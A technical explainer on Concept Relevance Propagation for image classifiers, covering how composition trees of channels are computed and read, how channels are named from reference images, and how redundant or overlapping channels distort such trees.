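5. For each of these *k* channels, run a new pass conditioned on the class, the root and that channel. Stop one layer further down, and again keep the top *k*.
6. Repeat step 5 for the newly found channels, adding one condition per level, until the tree is deep enough.

Achtibat and colleagues recommend choosing the root from an upper layer, where channels are more specialised. They also suggest looking at a channel's sub-concepts when the channel is hard to interpret. For example, they could not tell whether three relevant channels of `features.26` responded to the brushy texture of a lampshade in a photograph or to its lower edge.

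Their notation for step 5 is easy to misread. They write the condition set as $\theta = \{l:\{c_0\},\; l-1:\{c_1\},\,\ldots,\; l-1:\{c_k\}\}$, with all *k* channels inside one pair of brackets. Under the OR rule, a single pass with this set would add the *k* channels together again. The accompanying text specifies a separate pass for each channel, so the formula must stand for *k* condition sets, each with the root and one channel of the layer below.

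The root needs one pass, its *k* sub-channels need *k* passes, and their sub-channels need *k*². The channels in the bottom row need none, because the tree does not divide them further. For a tree with *d* levels below the root, the number of passes is

$$1 + k + k^2 + \dots + k^{d-1} = \frac{k^d-1}{k-1}$$

With *k* = 3 and *d* = 4, this comes to 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 passes. At the speed Achtibat and colleagues measured for heatmaps (512 passes in 11.6 seconds), this tree would take about one second. The passes for one level do not depend on each other, so a program can run them as a batch. Once it has the relevance of every neuron in a channel, it can also begin the next pass there instead of starting again from the class score.

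The pictures that illustrate the tree take longer to prepare than the numbers. On the same graphics card, finding reference examples for all thirteen convolutional layers among 50,000 images took 27 minutes, and masking the examples took another 50 minutes. Both steps are needed only once per network.

Depth is a more serious problem. Twelve convolutional layers lie below `features.28`, so a tree with *k* = 3 that reached the first of them would need 265,720 passes, or about an hour and forty minutes at the same speed. Its bottom row would have 531,441 entries for a layer with only 64 channels, and no one could read a tree that large. Achtibat and colleagues expect that manual analysis could quickly become infeasible and propose using an algorithm to condense the results into a report. They describe the hierarchical analysis in their paper as "not explored to the full extent".

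### What the percentages mean

The published diagrams have percentages on the lines between channels and on the channels. According to the captions, a line's percentage is the share of relevance that flows to the lower channel, and a channel's percentage is its relevance relative to the root.

In the toy network, with P as the root, the line from P to A would be labeled 75% and the line from P to B 25%. The line from B to V would be labeled 50%, because V receives half of B's relevance. The node V would be labeled 12.5%, because it receives 0.5 of P's 4 units of relevance. This equals the product of the percentages on the lines from P to V, 25% × 50%.

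U receives 75% of P's relevance through A and 12.5% through B, for a total of 87.5%. A diagram can give the two parts separately if it shows U twice, but only the total if it shows U once. The captions use the terms "global" and "overall" for a channel's relevance score, which suggests the total over all routes from the root. A single pass conditioned on the root is enough to compute these totals, but the percentages on the lines require additional passes.

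Each channel's percentage is relative to the root, not the class score. If the root accounts for 5% of the class score and a sub-channel has 40%, the sub-channel accounts for 2% of the class score through that root.

### Tree or merged graph

When a lower channel appears under several upper ones, a diagram can be a tree that repeats the channel under each of them, or a merged graph that shows it once with several lines leading to it. Achtibat and colleagues call their diagrams graphs, but their procedure computes the numbers for a tree, because each pass keeps all the conditions from the levels above.

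Those conditions matter because a channel can have different compositions under different upper channels. Suppose that B in the toy network has two positions, and that all of its input comes from U at the left position and from V at the right. P uses B only on the left, and Q uses B only on the right. If the diagram starts from the class score, B still receives 1 from P and 1.5 from Q. But B consists entirely of U under P and entirely of V under Q.

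A merged graph has one B, with a line of 1 to U and a line of 1.5 to V. None of the relevance that P passed to B went on to V, but a reader who follows the lines from P to B to V would conclude that 60% of it did. A merged graph can therefore contain paths that no relevance followed, even though each line is correct.

A tree avoids this error and can also have a separate heatmap for every path, but it gets large, as with the half a million entries for 64 channels. A merged graph grows much more slowly. To build one, a program could use the single pass from the root to pick, say, the nine channels with the highest totals in each layer, and then run one pass for each to get the lines. For the twelve layers below `features.28`, this would take 1 + 9 × 11 = 100 passes instead of the tree's 265,720.

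### What disappears when only the top *k* remain

The relevance that a tree leaves out accumulates from level to level. If the top three channels together receive 30% of the relevance of the channel above them at every level, the second row below the root accounts for 9% of the root's relevance and the fourth row for less than 1%.

Achtibat and colleagues report how widely relevance spreads over the channels of a layer, but for class scores rather than single channels. In `features.28`, averaged over 250 images, the 58 most relevant of the 512 channels accounted for 85% of the relevance in favour of the class, and the top 100 accounted for 95%. In a photograph of a tabby cat, the most relevant channel of the last convolutional layer had 5.8% of the total, so the top three had at most 17.4%. The composition of a single channel may be more concentrated, since a filter can have large weights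 for a few inputs. If it is not, a tree with two or three branches at each level omits most of each channel's composition.

The cut can also remove the most important channel of a layer. Suppose a root passes 10% of its relevance to each of ten sub-channels. Each sub-channel passes 2.5% of the root's relevance to each of three channels that no other sub-channel uses, and 2% to a channel W that all ten share. W receives 20% in total, eight times as much as any other channel in its layer. But it ranks fourth under every sub-channel, so a tree with *k* = 3 omits it.

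The single pass from the root would find W because it ranks the channels by their total relevance. Comparing each row of a tree with this ranking is therefore a sensible check. A channel that ranks high in the pass but is missing from the tree receives its relevance in small amounts through many routes.

### Three published trees

Achtibat and colleagues show three such diagrams for image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs. Each diagram describes a single photograph. The researchers chose the channel names after looking at reference examples.

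| Root channel | Network and layer | Photograph | Sub-concepts named in the caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 102, "animal on branch" | VGG-16, `features.28` | Bee Eater, a colourful bird | "wood (horizontal)", "brown, knobby", "colorful feathers", "colorful threads" |
| 469, "lizard legs and heads" | VGG-16 with batch normalisation, `features.40` | Green Anole, a lizard | heads, eyes, scales, legs, thin and thick tube-like objects |
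| 19, "animal in dry grassland" | VGG-16, `features.28` | Leopard | "trees, leaves and grass", "bushy, strawy", "dotted, spotted" |

All three trees cover the last three convolutions of the network. The trees for the bird and the leopard go from `features.28` through `features.26` to `features.24`. The tree for the lizard goes from `features.40` through `features.37` to `features.34`, the corresponding layers in the version with batch normalisation. Even in the lowest of these layers, a neuron's receptive field measures 132 × 132 pixels, about a third of the area of the image.

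The sub-concepts are therefore things like feathers and eyes rather than edges and colours. Achtibat and colleagues write that their diagrams show how abstract concepts arise from low-level patterns, but these three trees stop ten convolutions above the first layer. The same paper does trace a composition to the first layer in a small network that classifies heartbeats from electrocardiograms. In that network, channels for low and high signal amplitudes contribute to channels for a "low, rising signal" and a "highly peaking signal".

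The diagram shows the top two sub-concepts at each step. Some describe the branch and others the bird's plumage, which fits the root's name, "animal on branch". Achtibat and colleagues conclude that feathers, threads or fur together with horizontal structures activate the channel in this photograph. They add that different paths through the network may activate it.

The tree does not show whether the channel needs both the animal and the branch. Suppose a neuron receives a contribution of 3 from a wood channel and 3 from a feather channel. Without a bias, either input alone would activate it, so it detects an animal or a branch. With a bias of −4, the two inputs together give 2, but one alone gives −1, which the ReLU sets to zero, so the neuron detects an animal on a branch. The z⁺-rule, which the paper uses for these layers, ignores the bias and assigns half of the relevance to each input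 in both cases. To distinguish them, a researcher would have to look at the channel's activation for a bare branch and for a bird in flight.

**Lizard legs and heads.** The diagram for this root shows its top three sub-concepts. Achtibat and colleagues also continued the passes down to the pixels to get a heatmap for each path. The heatmaps show that each sub-concept concerns either the lizard's head or its legs. The tree therefore separates the two parts already listed in the root's name and adds a description of the legs as tube-like objects.

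The paper describes channel 469 as specialised in *green* lizard legs and heads, but none of the sub-concepts in the caption is a colour. Green may come from a channel that ranks below the top three. The channels for scales or legs may also respond more strongly to green ones, in which case the colour would appear only further down the tree. The tree does not extend far enough to tell which explanation is right.

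The heatmap for the "animal in dry grassland" channel covers both the leopard and the vegetation behind it. The channel's most important sub-concepts are for vegetation, and the spotted coat is less important. Without the tree, a person might have mistaken the channel for a leopard detector, since it contributes to the class "leopard" and its heatmap includes the animal.

The percentages are relative to channel 19, so they do not show that the network recognises leopards mainly by the grass around them. If this channel accounted for 3% of the leopard score and vegetation for 60% of the channel, vegetation would account for 1.8% of the score through this channel. Other channels of `features.28` may respond to the coat alone. The tree does not measure the background's influence, but it gives a reason to examine it, for example by pasting the same leopard onto a different background.

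### Networks with skip connections

In VGG-16, each convolution takes its input from the one before it, sometimes with a pooling layer in between, so the next level of the tree is always clear. This is not so in a ResNet. A ResNet consists of blocks, and each block adds its input to the result of its own convolutions:

$$y = x + F(x)$$

The direct path for $x$ is called a skip connection, or shortcut. LRP treats the addition $x + F(x)$ like any other sum and divides the relevance in proportion to the two terms. If $x$ is 3 and $F(x)$ is 1, a relevance of 4 splits into 3 for the shortcut and 1 for the convolutions.

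As a result, a convolutional layer in a ResNet need not receive the whole class score. Relevance is still conserved, but only across all parallel paths together. Achtibat and colleagues measured how relevance is distributed in ResNet34, using 250 images that the network classified with over 50% confidence. Most layers received less than 7% of the total. The convolution `layer3.0.conv2` received about 52%, whereas `layer3.4.conv1`, a few blocks higher, received about 0.6% because almost all the relevance bypassed it.

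They then set the channels of each of these two layers to zero, one after another. Doing this in `layer3.0.conv2` had a strong effect on the network's confidence. In `layer3.4.conv1`, the mean confidence was still above 80% after they had set every channel to zero.

A tree that goes from each convolution to the next one down could therefore have a whole row that accounts for less than 1% of the relevance. The channels in that row would be the most relevant of a layer that hardly matters for the prediction. Rescaling each row to 100% would hide this, so the shares need to remain relative to the root or the class score. Achtibat and colleagues recommend checking how much relevance a layer receives before examining its channels.

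Skip connections also complicate the masking. In a simple sequence of layers, a condition on one channel blocks every route that does not pass through it. In the block with $x = 3$ and $F(x) = 1$, suppose the condition is on a channel of the convolutional branch that accounts for half of $F(x)$, so 0.5 units of relevance pass through it. If the program masks only the other channels of the convolution, the 3 units on the shortcut also continue downwards, and the result is 3.5 instead of 0.5. The program therefore has to mask the shortcut too.

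One way to restore clear levels is to use the outputs of whole blocks, after the addition, as the rows of the tree. Every route then passes through exactly one neuron in each row. But most shortcuts connect each channel to the same-numbered channel in the previous block. The largest input of channel 10 may then be channel 10 of the previous block, so a branch of the tree could show nearly the same concept several times in a row.

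### The software

Achtibat and colleagues published their code as a Python package, zennit-crp. Its PyPI page, *Concept Relevance Propagation and Relevance Maximization*, includes a short example of the steps needed to build a tree. The user supplies the image and one or more condition sets, each with a class and the indices of the chosen channels. The program returns a heatmap and the relevances of every layer the user chose to record. Another function sums a layer's relevances by channel, and sorting these sums ranks the channels. To go one level down, the user adds the selected channel to the condition set and runs the program again.

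The example sets a condition on channel 50 of `features.27` and then ranks the channels of `features.40`. In VGG-16 with batch normalisation, `features.40` lies above `features.27`, so the backward pass reaches it before the condition takes effect. The ranking therefore shows the composition of the class rather than of channel 50. To decompose channel 50, a user would have to rank the channels of `features.24`, the next convolution below.

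In March 2026, the package's current version on PyPI was still 0.6.0, the version used in the paper's experiments. The PyPI page described the documentation as unfinished and listed a visualisation of the attribution graph as "coming soon". The licence, a variant of the BSD licence, permits others to modify the code and add these parts.

The package also inherits a restriction from Zennit, the library that does the LRP calculation. Zennit replaces the gradients that PyTorch computes for each module, PyTorch's term for a building block of a network. According to Zennit's *Getting started*, the library therefore works only on networks built entirely from modules, including their activation functions. A network that applies the ReLU as a plain function must be rewritten first. The Julia-XAI implementation does not depend on PyTorch. Its documentation demonstrates CRP on LeNet-5, a small network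 for handwritten digits with two convolutional layers of 6 and 16 channels. A complete composition of the upper layer has only 96 edges, so there is no need to cut it to the top *k*.

Researchers still use the 2023 version of zennit-crp. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) applies it to a network that computes a score for each cell type from a genetic sequence, to find which bases contribute to a cell type's score through a particular filter.

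## How the channels in a tree are given names

A program that builds a composition tree outputs channel numbers and percentages, but not names. In the tree for the Bee Eater photograph, the root is channel 102 of `features.28`. Achtibat and colleagues named this channel "animal on branch" after looking at its reference examples, which are dataset images that represent the channel. Selecting these images differently can lead to a different name.

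### Selecting images by activation

The established way is Activation Maximization (ActMax). A program runs every image in a dataset through the network, scores each one by how strongly the channel responds to it, and keeps the *k* images with the highest scores, often eight. Since a channel has one neuron per position, the score has to combine many activations. If $z_i(\mathbf{x})$ is the activation of the channel's neuron $i$ for image $\mathbf{x}$, the two usual scores are the sum and the maximum:

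$$\mathcal{T}^{\text{act}}_{\text{sum}}(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_i z_i(\mathbf{x}), \qquad \mathcal{T}^{\text{act}}_{\text{max}}(\mathbf{x}) = \max_i z_i(\mathbf{x})$$

Ranking images by the sum of a channel's activations favours those in which the channel responds in many places, such as images filled with one texture, while ranking by the maximum favours those with a single strong response. Suppose a channel with four positions has activations 9, 0, 0 and 0 for a picture of one trumpet, and 3, 3, 3 and 3 for a picture of a lawn. The trumpet ranks higher by the maximum (9 against 3) and the lawn by the sum (12 against 9).

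ActMax can also synthesise an image by adjusting pixels to maximise the activation. Achtibat and colleagues prefer dataset images because synthetic ones tend to be abstract, and people in earlier user studies found them harder to interpret. However, *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019) points out that the dataset may not contain the images that would reveal the most about a unit.

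### Selecting images by relevance

Relevance Maximization (RelMax), which Achtibat and colleagues introduced together with CRP, uses the same two scores with relevance in place of activation:

$$\mathcal{T}^{\text{rel}}_{\text{sum}}(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_i R_i(\mathbf{x}\mid\theta), \qquad \mathcal{T}^{\text{rel}}_{\text{max}}(\mathbf{x}) = \max_i R_i(\mathbf{x}\mid\theta)$$

The condition set θ usually contains only the image's true class. An image then ranks high if the channel contributed a lot to that class's score.

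A channel can respond strongly without contributing anything. Suppose channels F and G feed a single neuron in the next layer, which computes ReLU(F − G). For one image, F and G are both 10, so the neuron outputs 0. For another, F is 4 and G is 1, so it outputs 3. ActMax selects the first image as the better example of F because F is higher there. RelMax gives that image a score of 0 because G cancelled F and the neuron passed nothing on to the class.

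Achtibat and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.11 between the average activation and average relevance of the neurons in a channel of an intermediate ResNet layer. For one strongly active neuron, the correlation across images was 0.55. Relevance therefore depends only partly on activation.

Unlike ActMax, RelMax depends on the choice of LRP rules and favors images that the network classifies with high confidence, because relevance starts from the class score.

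### Cropping and masking

A whole photograph contains many things besides the one that made the channel respond. The first remedy is to crop the photograph to the receptive field of the channel's most active or most relevant neuron. A program can find this field by running a backward pass from the neuron using the flat rule, which ignores weights and activations. Every pixel that receives relevance is connected to the neuron and so belongs to the field.

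Cropping helps most in the lower layers. In `features.28` the receptive field covers most of the image, so the crop removes very little. Achtibat and colleagues therefore also mask the crop. They compute a heatmap that starts from the channel's own activations (it can also start from a class), smooth it, and black out every pixel below 40% of the heatmap's maximum.

They admit that they misread some examples themselves without these steps. In one set of full-size images, they noticed a red dot on a bird's head and a blue spark on a drilling machine, but the heatmaps marked the stripes on the bird's breast and the hair-like sparks at the machine's right. Another channel responds to red and orange, and in one example, a field of flowers, it had responded to a few pots near the bottom left corner.

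A mask can also hide relevant inputs, because under the z⁺-rule the heatmap leaves out inputs that inhibit the channel. If a channel responds to green only where there is no red, the masked examples will all be green, and someone naming the channel could not tell from them that red inhibits it.

### When activation and relevance suggest different names

In VGG-16 with batch normalisation, channel 361 of `features.30` responds most strongly to thin white lines. Its ActMax examples include spider webs and whiskers, while its RelMax examples mostly show written characters, some of them watermarks. Achtibat and colleagues conclude that activation indicates the general pattern and relevance indicates how the network specifically uses it.

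The same happens in the first layer of their bird classifier, a ResNet34 trained on the Caltech-UCSD Birds 200 dataset. ActMax selects green images for both channel 38 and channel 55, which differ in whether they suppress red or blue. RelMax selects yellow images for channel 55. In a picture with green and yellow parts, both channels responded strongly to the green, but relevance was highest on a green patch for channel 38 and on yellow feathers for channel 55. When the researchers fed the filters patches of uniform colour, adding red to green to make yellow strongly reduced channel 38's activation but barely changed channel 55's.

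The name "yellow" describes what channel 55 contributes to classifying these birds, but it is incomplete because the channel also responds to green. If the dataset had other classes, the channel might be useful mainly for detecting green.

A channel can activate strongly and still have little relevance. Channel 350 of `features.26` in VGG-16, for example, responds both to cars and to coarse patterns. Eight of the ten classes that activate it most on average are vehicles, and the other two are bananas and artichokes. But it is most relevant for alligators, limousines and crocodiles, which have grey in common. In the image that activates it most, an ambulance, it ranks only 27th in its layer by relevance, with 0.8% of the total (counting negative relevance as positive). In the image where it is most relevant, an alligator, it ranks second, with 5.1%.

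RelMax is the more natural choice for a tree that divides a class score, because it selects examples by relevance, which is also what the percentages measure. ActMax is still useful as a second view, and Achtibat and colleagues recommend looking at both.

### Sum or maximum

A name ought not to depend on whether the program added up a channel's values or took the largest. With ActMax it sometimes does. Achtibat and colleagues give two examples from VGG-16:

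| Selection | Channel 323, `features.28` | Channel 126, `features.26` |
|---|---|---|
| ActMax, sum | maritime scenes | round shapes, orange |
| ActMax, maximum | dogs' legs with long fur | bow ties and neckties |
| RelMax, sum | maritime scenes | bow ties and neckties |
| RelMax, maximum | maritime scenes | bow ties and neckties |

Water usually covers much of a picture, but the maximum uses only one position, so it can pick out an unusual image with one strong response. A bow tie is small, so the sum can rank an image containing one below an image with a weaker response spread over a large area. Nobody knows the size of a concept before looking at the examples, so the right score is hard to choose in advance.

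To see how general the problem is, Achtibat and colleagues measured the overlap between the images selected by the sum and by the maximum, for all thirteen convolutional layers of VGG-16 and for sets of 8 and 32 images. The overlap was generally larger for RelMax than for ActMax. The overlap between ActMax and RelMax, when both used the sum, was below 0.3, so most of the images differed.

The overlap is a rough measure. In the lower layers it is close to zero for both methods, even if all the examples show the same thing, because so many images contain, say, a red stripe that two selections rarely include the same ones. RelMax's advantage may also come partly from its smaller pool, since it considers only images for which the channel was useful. A name can still be wrong when the two scores agree, because both could favour the same unrepresentative images.

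### Examples for one class

A small set of top images can also be one-sided. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) describes an output neuron for "grocery store" that responds to both rows of produce and shopfronts. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* warns that the nine images that activate a unit most may show only one of the several things it responds to.

RelMax can select separate examples of a channel for each class. It sets θ to one class, computes the channel's relevance for that class in every image, and keeps the images where the relevance is highest. The images need no labels, because the network computes a score for every class whatever the image shows. ActMax needs labelled images to select examples for a particular class. Even then, a strong activation may come from another object in the picture or count against the class, as with the keyboard-key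 channel in pictures of remote controls.

Achtibat and colleagues show how examples from individual classes can clarify a channel's name. The overall examples for channel 457 of `features.28` suggest that red matters. The channel contributes most to the classes "strawberry", "ambulance" and "hen", whose examples show red berries, red stripes and the red skin on a hen's head. For channel 209, the top classes are "thimble", "limpkin" (a speckled wading bird) and "chain mail", which have little in common except a regular pattern of dots.

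The right name for a node in a tree can therefore depend on the photograph. Channel 361 mostly contributes to predictions through written characters, but for the class "puma" it does so through whiskers. In the tree of a puma photograph, the label "written characters" would be misleading, even though the overall RelMax examples suggest it. θ can also include the root of the tree, in which case the examples for a sub-channel come from images in which that sub-channel contributed to the root.

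### Images from another dataset

Sometimes the dataset itself is too uniform. For two channels of `layer3.0.conv2` in the bird classifier, the examples were mostly whole birds, often of the same species, which share many properties. After Achtibat and colleagues added images from ImageNet, it became clear that channel 10 responds to red spots and channel 130 to dots about three pixels wide. (One figure caption has the two names the wrong way round.)

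Adding images creates a difficulty for RelMax. A network trained on birds gives low scores to most pictures without birds, so every channel has low relevance in them and they rarely reach the top of the ranking. A program can correct for this by dividing each channel's relevance by the total for its layer, ignoring signs:

$$R_c^{\text{norm}} = \frac{R_c}{\sum_k |R_k|}$$

Suppose a channel has a relevance of 2 in a bird picture where the layer's total is 20, and 0.4 in a picture of a fire engine where the total is 2. The bird ranks first by raw relevance, but dividing by the total puts the fire engine first, with 0.2 against 0.1. The drawback is that confidence no longer filters out images for which the prediction means little. A bird classifier has to assign some bird species to a fire engine, and the channel's contribution to that choice may be accidental.

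### The name is an observer's reading

Even with suitable example images, someone has to decide what they have in common. Achtibat and colleagues include three explanations they found hard to interpret. One is the lampshade mentioned earlier. In a photograph of a koala, four of the five most relevant channels of `features.26` respond to the animal's face, but it is unclear which features of it. Three of them might encode fur, the eye or both. The fifth seems to represent a tapered shape, though the researchers could not tell how that applied to a koala.

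The third case is a Gray Catbird, classified by the bird network. The examples for channel 430 show grey birds, many with long, straight beaks, so the channel could respond to grey birds or to straight lines. It is also not clear whether two other channels respond to particular types of head. Achtibat and colleagues suspect that these ambiguities arise because all the images in the dataset show birds. They add that several channels may encode nearly the same thing, or that the concept may be too abstract for people to recognise. More images would not fix either of these problems.

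One name in a tree can also influence another. A person who has already called the root "animal on branch" may be quicker to interpret a brown texture below it as wood. If other people named each channel without seeing the rest of the tree, their agreement would be better evidence that the names fit together.

### Automatic names

A program that names channels would at least treat them all the same way. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) introduced such a program, MILAN, which learns from more than 50,000 descriptions that people wrote for sets of image regions. According to *DeViL* (2023), each set consisted of the 15 images that activated a unit most, masked to show only the regions where the unit was active.

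*CoSy* (2024) explains how MILAN chooses a description. For a set of masked images $E$, it looks for the description $s$ with the highest value of

$$\log p(s\mid E) - \lambda\,\log p(s)$$

where $p(s\mid E)$ is the probability of the description given the images and $p(s)$ its probability in general. The subtracted term favours specific descriptions over ones that would fit almost anything, and λ sets how much this counts. MILAN depends on its collection of human descriptions, which, as *CoSy* notes, limits its use on other kinds of images.

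MILAN's descriptions often differ from a person's in ways that would matter in a tree. In examples from *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, "hands of a person" harmlessly becomes "Human hands", but "horizontal lines" becomes "Diagonal lines" and "green animals and plants" becomes "Grass". A node called "grass" would suggest that the network relies on the background, while "green animals and plants" could refer to a lizard. Later systems trained on the same descriptions are only slightly closer to the human wording. On BERTScore, a measure of how similar two texts are in meaning, MILAN averages 0.362 and *DeViL* 0.382. Since both learn from what people wrote, they reproduce a typical observer's interpretation and do not provide an independent check on it.

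For a user study, Achtibat and colleagues ran MILAN on masked reference images and corrected its suggestions where necessary.

More recent methods use large general-purpose models instead of a special collection of descriptions. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) feeds the images that activate a channel into a model such as CLIP, which converts images and texts into vectors so that a picture and a fitting caption lie close together. Each channel gets a position in the same space, so a researcher can search thousands of channels by meaning. These positions depend on what CLIP represents, so if the classifier relies on a pattern that CLIP does not represent, the channel that detects it will end up near something else.

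*LINE* (2026) uses a language model and an image generator to improve a name over several rounds. It needs no training, but both models must have learned the concept, which is a problem for medical and satellite images. If a unit responds to several things, the search may produce a name for only one of them. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) tests whether names improve when the labelling model also receives contrastive examples, which are images to compare with the reference examples. It tests this on channels of two ResNets, among other units, and includes a case study on skin lesions. Contrastive examples address the problem with the Gray Catbird. A set of grey birds with straight beaks fits both names, but a grey bird with a curved beak that left the channel inactive would be evidence against "grey birds".

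Most of these methods describe only a channel's strongest responses, but the channels in a tree may be only moderately active in the photograph being explained. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) lists two methods that try to cover more of the responses. Clustered Compositional Explanations divide the range of a unit's activations into five parts and describe each part separately. In Linear Explanations, the name is a weighted sum, such as "3 × dog + 2 × cat".

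### Do people understand a channel from its examples?

If a name captures what a channel responds to, someone who knows the name should be able to predict how the channel responds to a new image. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) tested how well people make such predictions for nine networks. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it least, then chose which of two new images activated it strongly. For each network, at least 63 people judged 84 randomly chosen units, with 30 people per unit. A unit's interpretability score was the share of correct answers. Larger scale alone did not make networks easier to interpret.

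Participants can answer correctly without being able to name the unit, though. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) gives an example from this experiment where the least activating images make it obvious that the unit is not a corn detector, so a participant can rule out one of the two new images without any idea of what the unit does respond to. As a control, the study replaces the strongly activating examples with images that carry little or no information about the unit. If the test measured only understanding, participants would then have to guess and be right 50% of the time.

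In a more demanding task from *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), participants looked at five top images, wrote down the concept, and then predicted how strongly the unit would respond in each of 16 parts of ten other images. The study started with only 21 participants and covered two units, one for leafless branches and one for bodies of water. Both came from a sparse autoencoder, an additional network that re-expresses a layer's activations through many units, few of them active at a time. The researchers removed responses from people whose descriptions of both units were missing or very vague, such as "an object part". The experiment can therefore show how well a reasonable name predicts activations, but not how often people fail to find one.

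In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, 2021), crowd workers and experts judged which of two patches, when covered, would change a unit's activation more. The study found no evidence that synthetic images made people better at this than simple alternatives. The task is a fairly direct test of what a name should provide, since someone who believes that a channel responds to dogs' heads should expect its activation to change a lot when the head is covered.

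### Pictures that mislead on purpose

A network's owner may also want a channel to look harmless. *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* (2024) presents a way to change the synthetic image for a chosen feature, and demonstrates it on an "assault rifle" feature in a version of CLIP. The method is meant to work without altering the network's architecture or substantially reducing its performance, so that an auditor would have no obvious reason for suspicion. The paper also offers a simple technique for recovering the feature's true meaning.

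Dataset images are safer than synthetic ones in one respect. They are photographs, and a network may process a synthetic image quite differently from a photograph. But *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) argues that its theoretical results extend to dataset examples, and that someone could construct a network whose most activating photographs mislead. Without further assumptions about the network, a channel's response to its top images does not determine its response to other images.

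## Channels that share a concept or hold several

Several channels in a layer can respond to the same thing, and one channel can respond to several unrelated things. A composition tree misrepresents such channels, because each channel in it has one name and counts as a separate concept. Achtibat and colleagues build their trees this way but examine both cases elsewhere in their paper.

### A layer as a space of concepts

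At each position in an image, `features.28` of VGG-16 produces 512 activations, one per channel. These are the coordinates of a point in a 512-dimensional space whose axes are the channels. A weighted combination of channels, such as 0.8 times channel 3 plus 0.6 times channel 7, is a direction in this space. A direction that represents one concept is a concept direction. The concept space of a layer is the arrangement of its channels and directions by what they encode. In this space, channels that respond to similar things lie close together, some channels hold several concepts, and some concepts lie between the axes.

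*Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hesse, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why concepts and axes may not match. First, the network may encode its concepts along directions other than the axes, so a channel picks up part of several concepts and each concept involves several channels. The second reason is superposition, which means that a layer encodes more concepts than it has channels. A 512-dimensional space has room for only 512 directions at right angles to each other, so any further concepts have to overlap with existing ones. The overlap does little harm if the concepts rarely occur in the same picture, because later layers then seldom have to separate them at once.

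### Measuring whether two channels respond alike

To find channels with a common theme, Achtibat and colleagues compare where in an image two channels are active. Let $\mathbf{z}_m^q$ be the list of channel $q$'s activations in image $m$ after the ReLU, with one number per position. For $k$ reference examples of channel $q$, they compute the average cosine similarity between this list and that of another channel $p$:

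$$\cos(\phi)_{qp} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{m}\frac{\mathbf{z}_m^q\cdot\mathbf{z}_m^p}{\lVert\mathbf{z}_m^q\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{z}_m^p\rVert}$$

The fraction is 1 if the two lists are proportional, and 0 if the channels are never active at the same position. Suppose an image has four positions and channel $q$ has activations 4, 0, 2 and 0. A channel with 2, 0, 1 and 0 has a similarity of 1 to $q$, although it responds half as strongly. A channel with 0, 3, 0 and 0 has a similarity of 0. A channel with an activation of 1 everywhere has a similarity of 0.67, although it doesn't distinguish between the positions.

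The result depends on whose reference examples the calculation uses. A channel for regular patterns of any kind may respond to every keyboard, while a channel for keyboards ignores most other regular patterns. The two look alike on the keyboard channel's examples but not on the pattern channel's. Achtibat and colleagues therefore average the two directions of comparison:

$$\rho_{qp} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\cos(\phi)_{qp}+\cos(\phi)_{pq}\right)$$

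If the two values are 0.9 and 0.1, the similarity is 0.5. Because activations are never negative after the ReLU, $\rho$ lies between 0 and 1, so $1-\rho$ can serve as a distance. Achtibat and colleagues pass these distances to t-SNE, a program that draws a two-dimensional map that places similar items close together. They note elsewhere that such maps can misrepresent which items are neighbours, so $\rho$ is a more reliable measure of similarity than distance on the map.

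The measure compares where channels are active, not which concepts they represent. Neighbouring positions in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 are 16 pixels apart, so a channel for eyes and a channel for the fur around them could easily be active at the same positions. In a fully connected layer, each channel is a single neuron, so there are no positions to compare. The cosine is then 1 if both neurons are active and 0 otherwise, and its average over images only measures how often they are active together.

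### The button channels

One group on the map for `features.40`, the last convolution of VGG-16 with batch normalisation, lies around channel 446. Its reference examples show typewriter, laptop and telephone keys, remote-control buttons, round dials, and roof shingles seen at an angle. Achtibat and colleagues describe the shared theme as "button" or "small tile".

A person might want to merge such channels to simplify the explanation. Before doing so, Achtibat and colleagues looked at four of them, channels 7, 94, 357 and 446, which all show buttons or keys. They asked whether the four encode a concept jointly, duplicate one another, or help the network tell classes apart. For a picture of a remote control and a picture of a laptop, they compared the channels' activation maps with their relevance for the correct class. The activation maps were partly alike in each picture, but the relevances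 differed:

| Channel | What its examples show | Relevance for "remote control" | Relevance for "laptop" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 and 94 | round buttons and dials | positive | negative |
| 357 | keyboard layouts | negative | positive |
| 446 | round and angular buttons | none | none or weakly negative |

All four channels detect buttons, but a round button is evidence for a remote control and against a laptop. Channel 446 hardly matters for either class but is highly relevant for "typewriter keyboard". Achtibat and colleagues conclude that channels with correlated activations do not necessarily carry redundant information.

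The comparison supports this conclusion for channel 357 and the round-button channels, whose relevances have opposite signs. The support is weaker for channels 7 and 94, which both count for the remote control and against the laptop, so they could still be near duplicates. Researchers could test this by comparing the two channels' relevance for many more classes, or by setting one channel to zero and checking whether the other makes up for it.

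Two channels with similar activations respond in the same places, but the layers above may use them differently. The channels may also differ in composition, since two channels can reach similar activations from different lower-layer channels.

### What redundancy does to a tree

When several channels encode the same concept, they split its relevance. Suppose four stripe channels each receive 10% of a root's relevance and a single grass channel receives 12%. The grass channel ranks first, although stripes account for 40% in total, more than three times as much as grass. A tree with three branches would show grass and two of the stripe channels, and those two would look like separate concepts.

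Similarly, in one published explanation for a photograph of a hedge maze, four of the five most relevant channels in `features.21` of VGG-16 respond to stripes or parallel lines, which match the paths between the hedges. The fifth responds to green grass. The ordinary heatmap also marks trees in the background and two corners that these five channels do not explain. Achtibat and colleagues suggest grouping similar concepts in such a case, or looking for the most relevant channels in the unexplained regions.

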